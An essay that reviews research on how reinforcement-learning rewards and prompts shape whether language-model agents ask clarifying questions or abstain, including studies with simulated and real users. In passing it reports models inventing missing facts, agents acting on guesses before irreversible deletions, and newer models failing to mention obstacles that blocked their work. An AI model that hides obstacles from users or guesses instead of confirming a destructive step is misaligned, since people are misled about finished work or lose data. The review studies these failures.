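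Che and colleagues recommend nearly the same fix, but argue that accuracy should count for more than the Brier term. With equal weights, raising the chance of a right answer from 0 to 1% adds only 0.0001 to the expected reward, so training barely rewards improvement on questions the model always gets wrong. Doubling the weight on accuracy raises the gain to 0.0101. In their double-weight runs at 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions that cleared the confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. However, they read confidence from the model's internal activity, so the experiment doesn't test confidence stated in words, which is what RLCR uses.

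### Theory, data or chance?

Gao and colleagues attribute the collapse to the make-up of GRPO's groups, while Che and colleagues attribute it to shared parameters. The evidence favours shared parameters as the more general explanation, because the full-model runs collapsed under a method that doesn't divide by the spread of rewards within a group. Unfavourable groups could still speed up the collapse. The right weight for accuracy also remains a theoretical question, because neither paper compares different weights in a language model.

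Most of the other conflicts could come from differences in data or settings. The effect of the abstention reward seems to depend on the questions. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the ternary reward led the model to abstain on every question at some batch sizes but not others. Model size may matter too, since the 7-billion-parameter model recovered and the 1.5-billion-parameter one did not, but the larger model was run only once.

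Small differences in results could well be due to chance. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B three times with a reward that followed the confidence threshold stated in the prompt, and three times with a fixed reward. Only the random seed changed from one pair of runs to the next, but the first reward did better in two pairs and worse in the third.

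## Does rewarding task completion train asking and abstaining away?

Most of the rewards described so far give extra credit for a good question or a justified abstention. A plain completion reward scores only the result, so a coding agent gets 1 if its code passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Whether training on this reward makes a model stop asking questions depends on what happens after it asks one.

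Suppose GRPO samples eight rollouts of "delete the old reports". Six guess a folder, three of them correctly, and the other two ask which folder the user means. If nobody in the training environment replies, the two that ask delete nothing and score 0. That is below the group's mean of 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375, so training makes asking less likely. If a simulated user replies and both rollouts then delete the right folder, they score 1, which is above the new mean of 5 ÷ 8 = 0.625, so training makes asking more likely.

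| | Nobody replies | The user replies | All eight guess, four rightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Advantage of asking | −0.77 | +0.77 | – |
| Advantage of a right guess | +1.29 | +0.77 | +1.00 |
| Advantage of a wrong guess | −0.77 | −1.29 | −1.00 |

When nobody is there to reply, asking a harmless question gets as low a reward as deleting the wrong folder. In the last column, no rollout asked a question, so the model learns nothing about asking.

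An abstention can't be rescued by a reply. It always scores 0, so a completion reward can discourage it but never encourage it.

### Abstention on maths problems

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured this effect in four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know, but every problem had an answer, so that reply always received a reward of 0.

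They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions. UMWP contains maths word problems, SelfAware contains factual questions such as where all aliens are located, and SUM (Synthetic Unanswerable Math) contains competition problems that the researchers had altered. Refusal rates fell in all four models. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% afterwards. The paper reports a reduction of more than 80%, but this is relative to a low starting rate, since the models had refused at most about a fifth of the unanswerable questions on average before training.

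The proposed remedy is to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and give "I don't know" a reward of 1 on those. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable problems by editing solvable ones. In one, somebody writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, the rest average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. In the original problem, the integers start with 1, so the erased number is 7. Without that condition, they could also run from 27 to 44 with 37 erased. A model trained only on solvable problems assumed 18 integers and answered 37, while one trained on the mixture reasoned that the erased number could vary and replied "I don't know".

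The table compares ordinary training with training on the mixture. The first three columns give refusal rates on unanswerable questions, and the last gives accuracy on AMC23, a set of 40 solvable competition problems.

| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | SUM | AMC23 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 57% → 50% |
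| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 57% → 47% |

Shi and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minimal. That is fair for most of their sets of solvable problems, where accuracy usually changed by no more than five points, but not for AMC23, where three of the four models lost seven to ten points. Ten points on AMC23 is only four problems, but the researchers averaged eight runs and all four models got worse.

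The smallest model lost the most accuracy on AMC23 and barely learned to refuse maths problems. It refused about 90% of unanswerable questions only when 30% of the problems in the training mixture were unanswerable. A likely reason is that it almost never answered "I don't know", so training had little to reinforce until more unanswerable problems gave it more chances to say it. But when half the mixture was unanswerable, average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

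Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. The SelfAware results look like the best evidence of a general skill, because the models trained only on maths, but the 99% score doesn't show that the model can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Shi and colleagues tested no answerable factual questions, and a model that refused every question outside maths would score 100% on SelfAware.

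On solvable problems, the reward still treats "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, unlike a ternary reward. It encourages models to notice missing information but not to admit when a complete problem is too hard for them. Some of the training labels were also wrong. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's edits and judged 87% of them correct. About one in eight "unanswerable" problems may therefore have been solvable, and training would have rewarded the model for giving up on them.

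Adding unanswerable examples doesn't always work. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a search agent trained by reinforcement learning from scratch refused 52.2% of the questions, while one that had first gone through supervised fine-tuning kept answering the unanswerable ones. Liang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning alone gave their small model the strongest refusals on unanswerable questions, but also the most needless refusals of any training method they compared.

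A binary reward discourages abstention when it counts abstaining as a failure, but it doesn't have to count it that way. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Qwen3 8B learned to abstain when uncertain from a reward of 1 or 0 for factual truth, and its rate of wrong answers to short questions fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. A reply of "I don't know" makes no false claim, so it presumably received a reward of 1.

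### Models trained to reason

Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar loss across the wider range of questions in AbstentionBench. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the instruction-tuned models they were built on. Abstention on questions that called for it fell by 24% on average. It fell even in maths and science, where reasoning training is supposed to help most, and the models often invented facts that the questions left out.

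This comparison is weaker evidence about completion rewards than it seems, because the developers of both models taught them to reason by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by another model. The habit of always answering may have come from those examples, and the model that wrote them may have acquired it through reinforcement learning, but the comparison can't separate the effects of the two training methods.

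The saved copies of Tülu 3 from each stage of training provide more direct evidence. In both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions, abstention on most kinds of question improved during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then declined after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. On questions with missing context, however, abstention dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data contained too few such questions. So completion rewards probably weaken abstention in general, but they weren't the main reason this model abstained less when context was missing.

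As s1.1's reasoning budget rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it solved more problems, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of altered maths problems and got worse on another. The written reasoning expressed uncertainty more often than the final answers did. This could mean the models noticed something was wrong with a question and answered anyway. But s1.1 was also trained to second-guess itself, and counting its doubts as abstentions produced more false alarms on answerable questions.

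*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, uses the term "attempt inflation" for the tendency of models trained this way to attempt far more questions. Some of the accuracy gained from reinforcement learning may therefore come from answering questions the model would once have declined, which is an improvement on a maths test with no penalty for errors.

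### PPP, an agent with a user to ask

None of those models had a user who could reply during training. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained agents that did, using an environment called UserVille. Their method, PPP, is named after its goals of productivity, proactivity and personalization.

A language model rewrites each precise request as a vague one, keeping at most one key detail. This shortens software issues from an average of 194 words to 11, and research questions from 97 to 18. One research question describes a teenager who was reported missing several times, gives the dates and ages, and asks what colour shirt they were wearing when they disappeared in 2018. The vague version asks only what colour shirt "they" were last seen wearing that year. GPT-5 Nano simulates the user and can see the precise version.

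Each simulated user also has one of 20 preferences about questions. Some want short questions, some want multiple choice, and some want no questions. Eight preferences appear only in testing, such as wanting questions in Italian or questions that contain a joke.

The reward has three parts:

R = task score + effort term + preference term

The effort term depends on how hard each question is for the user. A low-effort question can be answered from the precise request. A medium-effort question asks for something the user doesn't know, and a high-effort question would require the user to read code or documentation. The agent gains 0.05 if all its questions are low-effort, and loses 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. The preference term adds 0.05 if the agent follows the user's preference. The penalties for ignoring it vary, and the agent loses 1 point if it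 asks anything of a user who wants no questions.

Sun and colleagues used a variant of GRPO to train Seed-OSS-36B to find the functions that must change to fix a software issue, and to answer research questions by searching a collection of documents. They also trained versions without some parts of the reward. The scores below are out of 100, with the software task first and the research task second.

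| Training | Task score | Proactivity | Personalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 / 18.2 | 43.7 / 37.6 | 69.1 / 64.8 |
| Task score only | 56.8 / 25.5 | 42.5 / 39.6 | 57.4 / 48.2 |
| Without the effort term | 53.4 / 23.0 | 37.8 / 44.8 | 94.2 / 77.2 |
| Without the preference term | 55.5 / 26.6 | 87.2 / 47.4 | 47.3 / 55.5 |
| Full PPP | 56.3 / 26.6 | 75.6 / 47.7 | 89.3 / 76.9 |

The paper concludes that training only for the task harms interaction. The table supports this for personalization, which fell 11.6 points on software and 16.6 on research. Proactivity hardly changed, falling 1.25 points on software and rising 2.00 on research.

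Neither score measures whether the agent asks when it should. Personalization is averaged only over sessions in which the agent asked something, so it leaves out sessions in which the agent correctly asked nothing because the user wanted no questions. It mostly measures whether the question had the form the user wanted. In one run without the preference term, the share of questions written in JSON for a user who required that data format fell from about 100% to 30%. The model had become worse at following instructions, which matters, but it was still asking questions.

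Proactivity is the share of sessions that demand little effort from the user. A session fails if the agent asks any medium- or high-effort question, or if it gives a wrong solution to a vague request without asking anything. Training on the task alone raised the software score by 18 points, so fewer of the sessions without questions should have ended in a wrong solution. That would raise proactivity even if the agent's questions were getting worse. Since proactivity barely changed, the agent could have been asking better questions, worse questions or fewer questions.

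A preliminary experiment on the effort term says more about asking itself:

| Effort term | Questions | Good questions | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51% |
| Penalties only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 93% |

In the main software experiment, the agent started with about 0.5 questions per session. Training without the effort term evidently multiplied its questions instead of eliminating them, as the worked case predicts when the user replies. The preference term may have contributed if this run kept it, since some simulated users want at least three questions. The agent asked more than twice as many good questions as the one trained with the full effort term, but nearly half of its questions were wasted. Asking freely didn't seem to improve the work either, because the version without the effort term had slightly lower task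 scores than full PPP in the main experiment.

### What clipping does to the penalties

Before calculating a rollout's advantage, Sun and colleagues clip its total reward to between 0 and 1. These are the results for a task that the agent either solves or fails, leaving out the preference term:

| Rollout | Total | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds after one low-effort question | 1.05 | 1 |
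| Succeeds after one high-effort question | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fails after one low-effort question | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Fails after one high-effort question | −0.5 | 0 |
| Fails after five high-effort questions | −2.5 | 0 |

The reward can't go below 0, so the penalties for pestering the user affect only rollouts that earn something for the task. The bonus affects only rollouts that fall short of a perfect result, which already earns the maximum reward. The floor at 0 may be one reason why PPP raised proactivity by 32 points on software but only 10 on research, where the agent failed about three quarters of the tasks and the penalties seldom had any effect.

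The formula as printed clips each rollout's own reward but subtracts the mean of the unclipped rewards. If four rollouts all fail with total rewards of 0, −0.5, −0.5 and −1, the mean is −0.5 and every clipped reward is 0. All four then get the same positive advantage, including the one with the worst questions. This may be a notation error, but if the code does the same, training would sometimes reinforce useless questions on the hardest tasks.

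### The trained agent with real users

Despite these oddities, the full method taught the agent to tell vague requests from precise ones. The share of sessions in which it asked questions rose from 50% to 100% on vague software issues and from 51% to 85% on vague research questions. It still rarely asked about precise requests. This behavior also carried over to a harder task, in which the agent had to edit the code and pass the project's tests. Its success rate rose from 29% to about 36% on 100 vague issues. It fell from 55.8% to about 53% on the precise versions, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

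Sun and colleagues then recruited 33 people with programming experience to work through 100 software issues with each of three agents. The participants, who didn't know which agent was which, started with a short message and answered the agent's questions as they came up.

| | GPT-5 | Seed-OSS-36B | Seed-OSS-36B after PPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 3.79 | 3.45 | 3.75 |
| Problems solved | 85% | 70% | 71% |

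The trained agent solved only slightly more problems than the untrained one, so people probably rated it higher because of how it worked with them. It asked at least one question in 98% of sessions, against about 35% for the other two agents, and participants considered the number of questions about right in 79% of its sessions. They complained more often that the other agents asked too little. Still, they found some of the trained agent's questions generic or excessive, and it sometimes repeated itself when they couldn't supply a detail. It also asked more high-effort questions than the other agents, although its training had penalized them. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to a gap between the effort the simulator estimated and the effort real people felt.

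The participants could also see the full problem description and the correct fix, so they could answer questions that a user who had only noticed a bug could not. Nobody tested the version trained only on the task score, so the study doesn't show whether people would have found that agent worse to work with.

### Questions that rarely change the result

In experiments from autumn 2026, training with a completion reward made an agent less likely to ask again when a customer's confirmation was hidden. *Not Every User Says It All* trains agents to handle simulated shop customers, with a reward that depends on whether the shop's database ends up correct. In some tests, a program replaced parts of the customer's replies with "[inaudible]". When this hid the customer's "yes" to a proposed change, an untrained 4-billion-parameter agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time.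 After training with customers whose replies arrived intact, the agent went ahead 78% of the time.

Agents in training still asked other kinds of questions. When the program hid something the agent needed, such as an order number, they asked for it in 76% of cases. (These agents trained with partly inaudible customers, so the two figures don't describe the same model.) A completion reward could explain the difference, because an agent may be unable to finish without the order number but can make a change without the customer's "yes". The database will be correct as long as the customer wanted the change, which was presumably almost always true in these tasks. In a real shop, some customers change their minds, and the agent would find out by asking again.

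In a separate experiment with booking tasks, a bonus of 0.1 for asking about lost information did not change this behaviour. The bonus gave a different training signal from the task reward in fewer than 7% of groups, which was too few to have an effect.

Training can also eliminate questions whose answers would have increased the reward. In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's jacket game, all five models trained with GRPO kept asking first questions, but one stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 practice tasks, even though the reward strongly favoured asking them. Fewer than one practice task in ten needed a second question, so the model had few chances to learn the value of asking one.

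Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, found the same weakness in medical tasks, where mistakes matter more. They trained MedGemma, a 4-billion-parameter medical model, on three simulated tasks: refilling prescriptions, assessing chest or abdominal pain, and adjusting the dose of a drug that prevents blood clots. The model can ask about one finding at a time, and the simulator always replies truthfully. The model loses 0.03 points for each question. Because the researchers wrote the simulator's rules, they could calculate the best sequence of questions for every case.

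Training on the final score often raised the average reward but made the agent's questioning worse. The agent tended to settle on a single question, or to choose a middling action adequate for common cases but wrong for rare emergencies. In one high-risk case of abdominal pain, the best sequence gathers four findings before emergency treatment, but the trained agent acted after one. Supervised training beforehand didn't prevent this. After learning to gather evidence carefully, one model raised its average reward by asking fewer questions and did worse on high-risk patients.

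Training could easily eliminate such questions. Asking three more in every case loses 0.09 points per case. If the answers change the decision in only one case in thirty, they have to add 2.7 points in that case to make up for the loss. The better policy is to ask them only when the first answers look worrying, but training can reinforce that policy only after the model happens to try it.

On the pain task, Murphy and Saenz added credit for each question that reduced uncertainty about how ill the patient was. Average results improved across three training runs, and none repeated the collapse on high-risk cases seen in one of the earlier runs. Only two of the 60 patients in the test set were high-risk, so the experiment is better evidence of how the failure happens than of how often it happens. The right amount of credit differed between tasks, and too much made the agent ask unnecessary questions.

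Preserving the number of questions isn't enough either. When Li and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter version of CIGAsk without its information-gain reward but with the bonus for asking at the right time, it asked about as often as the full version, but its answers after those questions scored close to zero.

Rewarding task completion trains abstention away if abstaining counts as a failure, though supervised fine-tuning can reduce abstention before that. It also trains questions away when nobody in the training environment replies. When a user does reply, it tends to preserve or increase the questions an agent needs to finish its task, along with wasteful ones unless they are penalized. It may still remove confirmations and follow-up questions that matter only in rare cases, including ones that may stop an agent from deleting the wrong archive.

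## Do habits learned from simulated users hold with real people?

Agents learned nearly all the questioning habits described so far from simulated users, which are usually given the whole request. The simulator prompt in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* includes the line "You know what you meant" and a written statement of that meaning. A real person who wants "the old reports" deleted may not have decided which ones. An agent trained with such a simulator learns to expect precise answers to precise questions and gets no practice with users who answer "I'm not sure".

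The simulator also always replies, so an agent trained with it may guess when a real user doesn't. In the earlier two-folder example, asking was better than stopping at once if the chance of a reply was above 10%, provided that the agent stopped if none came. If it guesses instead, it loses 1 point on average, and the chance of a reply must be above 55% for asking to be worthwhile.

People forget order numbers and misremember dates, while a simulator copies both from its prompt, so training gives an agent little incentive to check what users tell it. Simulated users can also be wrong when their prompt doesn't contain the answer. In one case from *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website's data were for 2024, and all four attempts failed. The agent succeeded when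 it worked from the original request without asking a question.

Finally, simulated users don't tire of questions, so unless the developer penalises each question, the agent may learn to ask far more than a person would put up with. A simulator may also reveal more per question than a person would. M R and colleagues told theirs to give one detail at a time, but 31% of its answers to an assistant trained with a patient user contained two or more hidden details. The assistant had asked specifically for only 18% of the details. It got 81% by naming just the topic, for example by asking about the dog in a picture and learning the dog's colour. The simulator volunteered almost nothing off the topic, so the assistant wasn't cheating, but a busy person might say less.

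### People in place of the simulator

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators as the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, always GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. A simulator often gives a name, email address, order number and date in its first message, while a person might write only that they need help with a return. An agent therefore has less to ask about when it is trained with a simulator.

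The people also disagreed with the test's automatic check, which compares the final state of the database with the expected one. They judged 71% of the runs that failed the check to be successes, and 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. Training an agent with a completion reward based on this check could teach it the wrong habits even if the simulated customer were perfectly realistic.

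### Ask2Decide

*From Questions to Decisions*, a work-in-progress paper from November 2026 by a different Zhou and co-workers, compares real and simulated users on planning tasks. Its test, Ask2Decide, has 43 tasks such as routing vehicles, scheduling jobs and rostering nurses. The agent receives a short request and incomplete records, and the user knows some facts about today that the records lack. In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 must be back by 11:40, but today the deadline is 10:00. Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important, but the best plan is the same whether or not that is true.

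An optimization solver determines which facts matter. It gives each plan a loss, which is 1 if nobody could carry the plan out and otherwise the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to 1. The value of knowing a fact is its regret:

regret = minimum over plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if it is true)

Regret is the loss an agent risks with its safest plan if it doesn't know a fact. Suppose the best route costs 100 if a road is open and 120 if it is closed. Avoiding the road has a loss of 0.2 if it is open and 0 if it is closed. Using the road has a loss of 1 if it is closed. The safest plan is to avoid the road, so the regret is 0.2.

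A fact can cost the user money and still not be worth asking about. In a task about blending sweets, today's price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so the regret from not knowing the price is zero. Regret also depends on what else the agent knows. The 10:00 return has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that has only the records, and 0.007 for one that knows all the other hidden facts.

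There are 235 hidden facts in total. The solver found that 131 of them affect the best plan. Another 95 are "twins", which resemble useful facts but leave the best plan unchanged. The user may answer only questions about a specific item, so "Any other constraints?" reveals nothing. If the user rejects the first plan, the agent can revise it twice.

Nineteen people played the user in 79 sessions covering 22 tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. They could see the hidden facts and a check of each plan. After a wrong plan, they left out the fact that would have corrected it in 43% of their replies, often saying just that the plan was wrong. A language model playing the user with a simple prompt left it out in 7% of its replies.

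An agent trained with that simulator could learn to submit a guess and wait for the correction, because the correction nearly always comes. This is a prediction, since the researchers trained no agents. The simulator was harder in one respect, because the agent's first plan was impossible to carry out in 48.5% of runs with the simulator and 32.9% of sessions with people. After revisions, those figures fell to 6.1% and 7.6%, so the agent usually recovered even when people withheld the fact.

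The researchers then used the sessions to calibrate a better simulator, CalOp. It accepts, rejects, hints or corrects at the same rates as people did, selects the facts relevant to the question, and writes replies as long as a person's. After a wrong plan, it left out the fact that would have corrected the plan in 48% of replies. Across 11 measures, its replies differed from people's about half as much as the simple simulator's did, although that comparison includes some of the people whose sessions were used for the calibration.

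Four models then attempted each of the 43 tasks once, with CalOp as the user. The last two columns show the share of useful facts and the share of twins that the agent learned before its first plan.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan infeasible | Loss, first plan | Loss, given every fact | Useful facts | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
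| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

When the models had every fact at the start, only 5% to 28% of plans were infeasible, so most of the failures came from missing information. The models that asked regularly learned useful facts only slightly more often than twins, and on 17 of the larger tasks that difference disappeared. On those tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the twins. *PersonaCUABench* found that agents' questions were similarly poorly targeted. Of 609 questions, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out and 53% concerned one the user had already stated.

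These results probably don't depend much on the choice of simulator. In a separate comparison on 24 of the smaller tasks, DeepSeek's first plan was infeasible 16 times with CalOp and 14 times with the simple simulator.

### Does a more realistic simulator train a better assistant?

Ask2Decide tests general-purpose models. The best evidence on training comes from Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one 3-billion-parameter assistant with different simulated users and kept the rest of the training the same. One simulator was a language model told to role-play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages real people sent to ChatGPT. Then 283 people wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements with two assistants side by side and picked the better reply at each turn.

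An assistant's high score with the simulated user it trained with was a poor guide to what people would prefer. Role-play training raised the assistant's score in simulation from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people chose it over the untrained assistant 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They chose the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator over the untrained one 58.1% of the time. When both trained assistants talked to the fine-tuned simulator, the one trained with role-play scored 72.9 and the one trained with that simulator scored 82.5.

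Role-play may still be useful. People preferred CollabLLM, which also practised with a role-playing model, to its untrained version. CollabLLM's reward favoured asking questions, whereas Suh and colleagues' judges scored the general quality of the replies, which may explain the difference. Suh and colleagues' experiment with people covered only writing. On an automatic test, their two simulators made no significant difference to maths or coding.

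Fine-tuning on chat logs may not produce a good simulated customer. Zhou and colleagues tested four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to simulate users or sound human. On an index of similarity to people, these models scored between 47 and 67, while the best general-purpose model scored 76 and people scored 93 when compared with one another. The fine-tuned models probably scored lower because they are worse at following complicated instructions. One sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer service agent. Prompting is not an easy fix either, since GPT-5-mini's score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 when the researchers wrote their findings into its prompt.

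Other simulators try to represent what the user is thinking. In *UserLM-R1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one that reasons before each reply and tracks its own trust, emotion, patience and participation. When human judges compared it with DeepSeek-R1, it won 168 comparisons and lost 42 on replies to manipulative agents, but won 44 and lost 48 on whole conversations. The second result doesn't support their claim that it consistently outperforms DeepSeek-R1. Sales and recruitment agents trained with it did better than agents trained with DeepSeek-R1, especially with assertive customers, but they were learning to negotiate and screen candidates, which takes different skills from clarifying a request.

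*Know You First and Be You Better* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) infers a profile of each user from a real conversation, including their goals, personality and writing style, and trains a simulator to talk like that person. The simulator's messages were closer in meaning to the real ones than those GPT-4o wrote without a profile (53.4 against 40.2 on a similarity score). The researchers used the simulator to evaluate existing models.

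In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user privately rate each of the assistant's replies before answering it, and used the ratings as the reward. This more than halved the computing needed for training, because it required no separate judge. But the resulting assistant did only slightly better on an automatic test, meeting 41.4% of the requirements compared with 40.5% for one trained on a role-playing model's ratings, and no people tried either assistant.

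None of these experiments measured whether a more realistic simulator led a model to ask better clarifying questions. The closest evidence is about the simulator's accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained CIGAsk with a weak simulator that often misstated what the user wanted, the model asked on 46% of ambiguous requests instead of 87%. Training on inaccurate replies can apparently make a model ask less often, but this doesn't show that training on short or impatient replies would make it ask better questions.

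### Moving to new tasks

Levy, Yehudai and colleagues reported in *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (September 2026) that a questioning habit learned on research questions carried over to customer service. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to search documents by asking questions. At one point in a recorded attempt, they tried eight alternative questions, continued the attempt after each, and trained the model to prefer the question that led to more of the necessary evidence.

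They put this questioner, without further training, into an agent that served simulated customers. The table shows the share of tasks completed under two versions of the prompt.

| Questioner | Retail, first prompt | Retail, second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 13% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 34% | 32% |

Training raised success on airline tasks by 6.9 and 6.4 percentage points. The test covered only 25 retail and 17 airline tasks, but with each prompt the trained model did better than the untrained one on ten retail tasks and worse on none.

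However, these questions went to the shop's records and never to the customer. In one task, a customer wanted to exchange some boots but couldn't remember the order number or email address. An untrained agent asked for them sixteen times. The trained one used the customer's name and postcode to find the account, then found the order and the right size. This spares the customer questions the agent can answer by looking, but it isn't learning to ask the customer. The number of follow-up messages the customer had to send, which the researchers had chosen in advance as their main measure, showed no clear improvement over the untrained model. Part of the gain in success may also come from getting stuck in loops less often, since the share of retail questions that exactly repeated an earlier one fell by about 61 percentage points.

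Several other papers claim transfer but used simulated users in both training and testing. HiL-Bench reports transfer between software and database tasks, Deng and colleagues moved their clarifier from retail to airline tasks, and PPP reports improvement on harder coding tasks. Levy and colleagues trained without a simulated user, but their customer-service results depend on one.

*Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) directly tested the switch from a simulated user to a person, using an agent trained to find and handle objects. On the same 50 tasks, the agent succeeded 29 times with the simulated user and 27 times with the person, although the person's replies averaged 4.3 words and the simulator's 30.2. The extra failures came mainly from replies that didn't distinguish the right object from similar ones. The result is encouraging, but with only 50 tasks, the true gap in success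 rate could be much larger than the observed four percentage points. Human testers also liked PPP's trained agent.

Even the people in these studies often had more information than an ordinary user. Zhou and colleagues' customers worked from written instructions, and Ask2Decide's participants, like PPP's testers, could read the information the agent was missing. They could be terse or impatient, but they seldom had to say they didn't know. *Not Every User Says It All* points out that the people who describe their needs least completely often have the least technical experience, and an agent trained on well-informed users has had the least practice with them.

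## Does training do better than a prompt or an outside rule?

Training a model to ask or abstain takes example tasks, a simulated user or a grader, and access to the model's weights. A developer building on a commercial model often has none of these. They can still write instructions into the prompt, or add a rule outside the model to determine each time whether the agent should ask, act or stay silent.

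### Prompts that discourage or invite questions

OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-5 includes a prompt block for developers who want an agent to work longer without interruption. It tells the agent not to ask the user to confirm or clarify assumptions, because the agent "can always adjust later". Instead, the agent should choose the most reasonable assumption, act on it, and write it down for the user afterwards. Stating the assumption afterwards is too late if the agent has permanently deleted something. Elsewhere, the guide recommends making an agent much quicker to ask before it deletes a file than before it runs a search, but a developer who copies only the block doesn't get that exception.

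OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (Singh and Okcular, 2025) offers prompt text with nearly the opposite effect. It tells the agent to respond to an ambiguous request by asking up to three precise questions, or by setting out two or three interpretations with labelled assumptions. But the guide's sample instructions for web research forbid clarifying questions and tell the agent to cover every plausible meaning, and those for interface design tell it to pick the simplest valid interpretation.

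An agent that never asks may therefore be following its developer's instructions, and how often Claude Code asks in Anthropic's field data also depends on the product's instructions. But instructions don't fully explain why agents ask too little. Agents in HiL-Bench are instructed to ask, and the GPT models still missed most of the blockers.

The same instruction can also affect two models differently. Cursor, which makes a code editor, prompted its agent to gather information thoroughly, with more tool calls or clarifying questions as needed. According to OpenAI, this worked well with older models but made GPT-5 search repeatedly on small tasks. Cursor also found that GPT-5 sometimes interrupted long tasks to ask what to do next. It reduced these interruptions by telling the model that users see each edit as a proposal and can reject it. Users can reject an edit with a click, so the agent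 has good reason to ask less, but this wouldn't apply to a permanent deletion.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as asking the user a question when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, the company's coding agent, the model can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If the user doesn't respond, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate, but waits before making consequential decisions. This is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't separate what the model learned in training from the effect of Codex's instructions.

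A newer model can also be worse at reporting problems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user who isn't told about the missing file may think the work is finished, which an honest abstention would prevent. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduced these omissions. So a prompt can correct much of what training leaves wrong, but a developer who builds a different agent on the same models would have to add similar instructions.

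### Rating the request before acting

An agent might report low confidence because the task is hard or because the request is vague, but it should ask the user a question only when the request is vague. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore prompts the agent for two ratings at every step. Before choosing an action, the agent rates how incomplete the request is, where 0 means that only one reading is correct, 0.5 that the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 that critical details are missing. If this rating is 0.5 or above, the agent must ask. The agent also rates its confidence in the action it chooses.

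Matsnev tested this on shopping tasks and simulated household tasks, after removing details from half of them. For example, one instruction became "Put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about such a task, it received the full instruction. The table compares household-task results for the new prompt and for one that requests a single confidence score.

| Model | Asked when a detail was missing | Tasks completed |
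|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26% → 48% | 36% → 46% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 90% → 93% | 54% → 23% |
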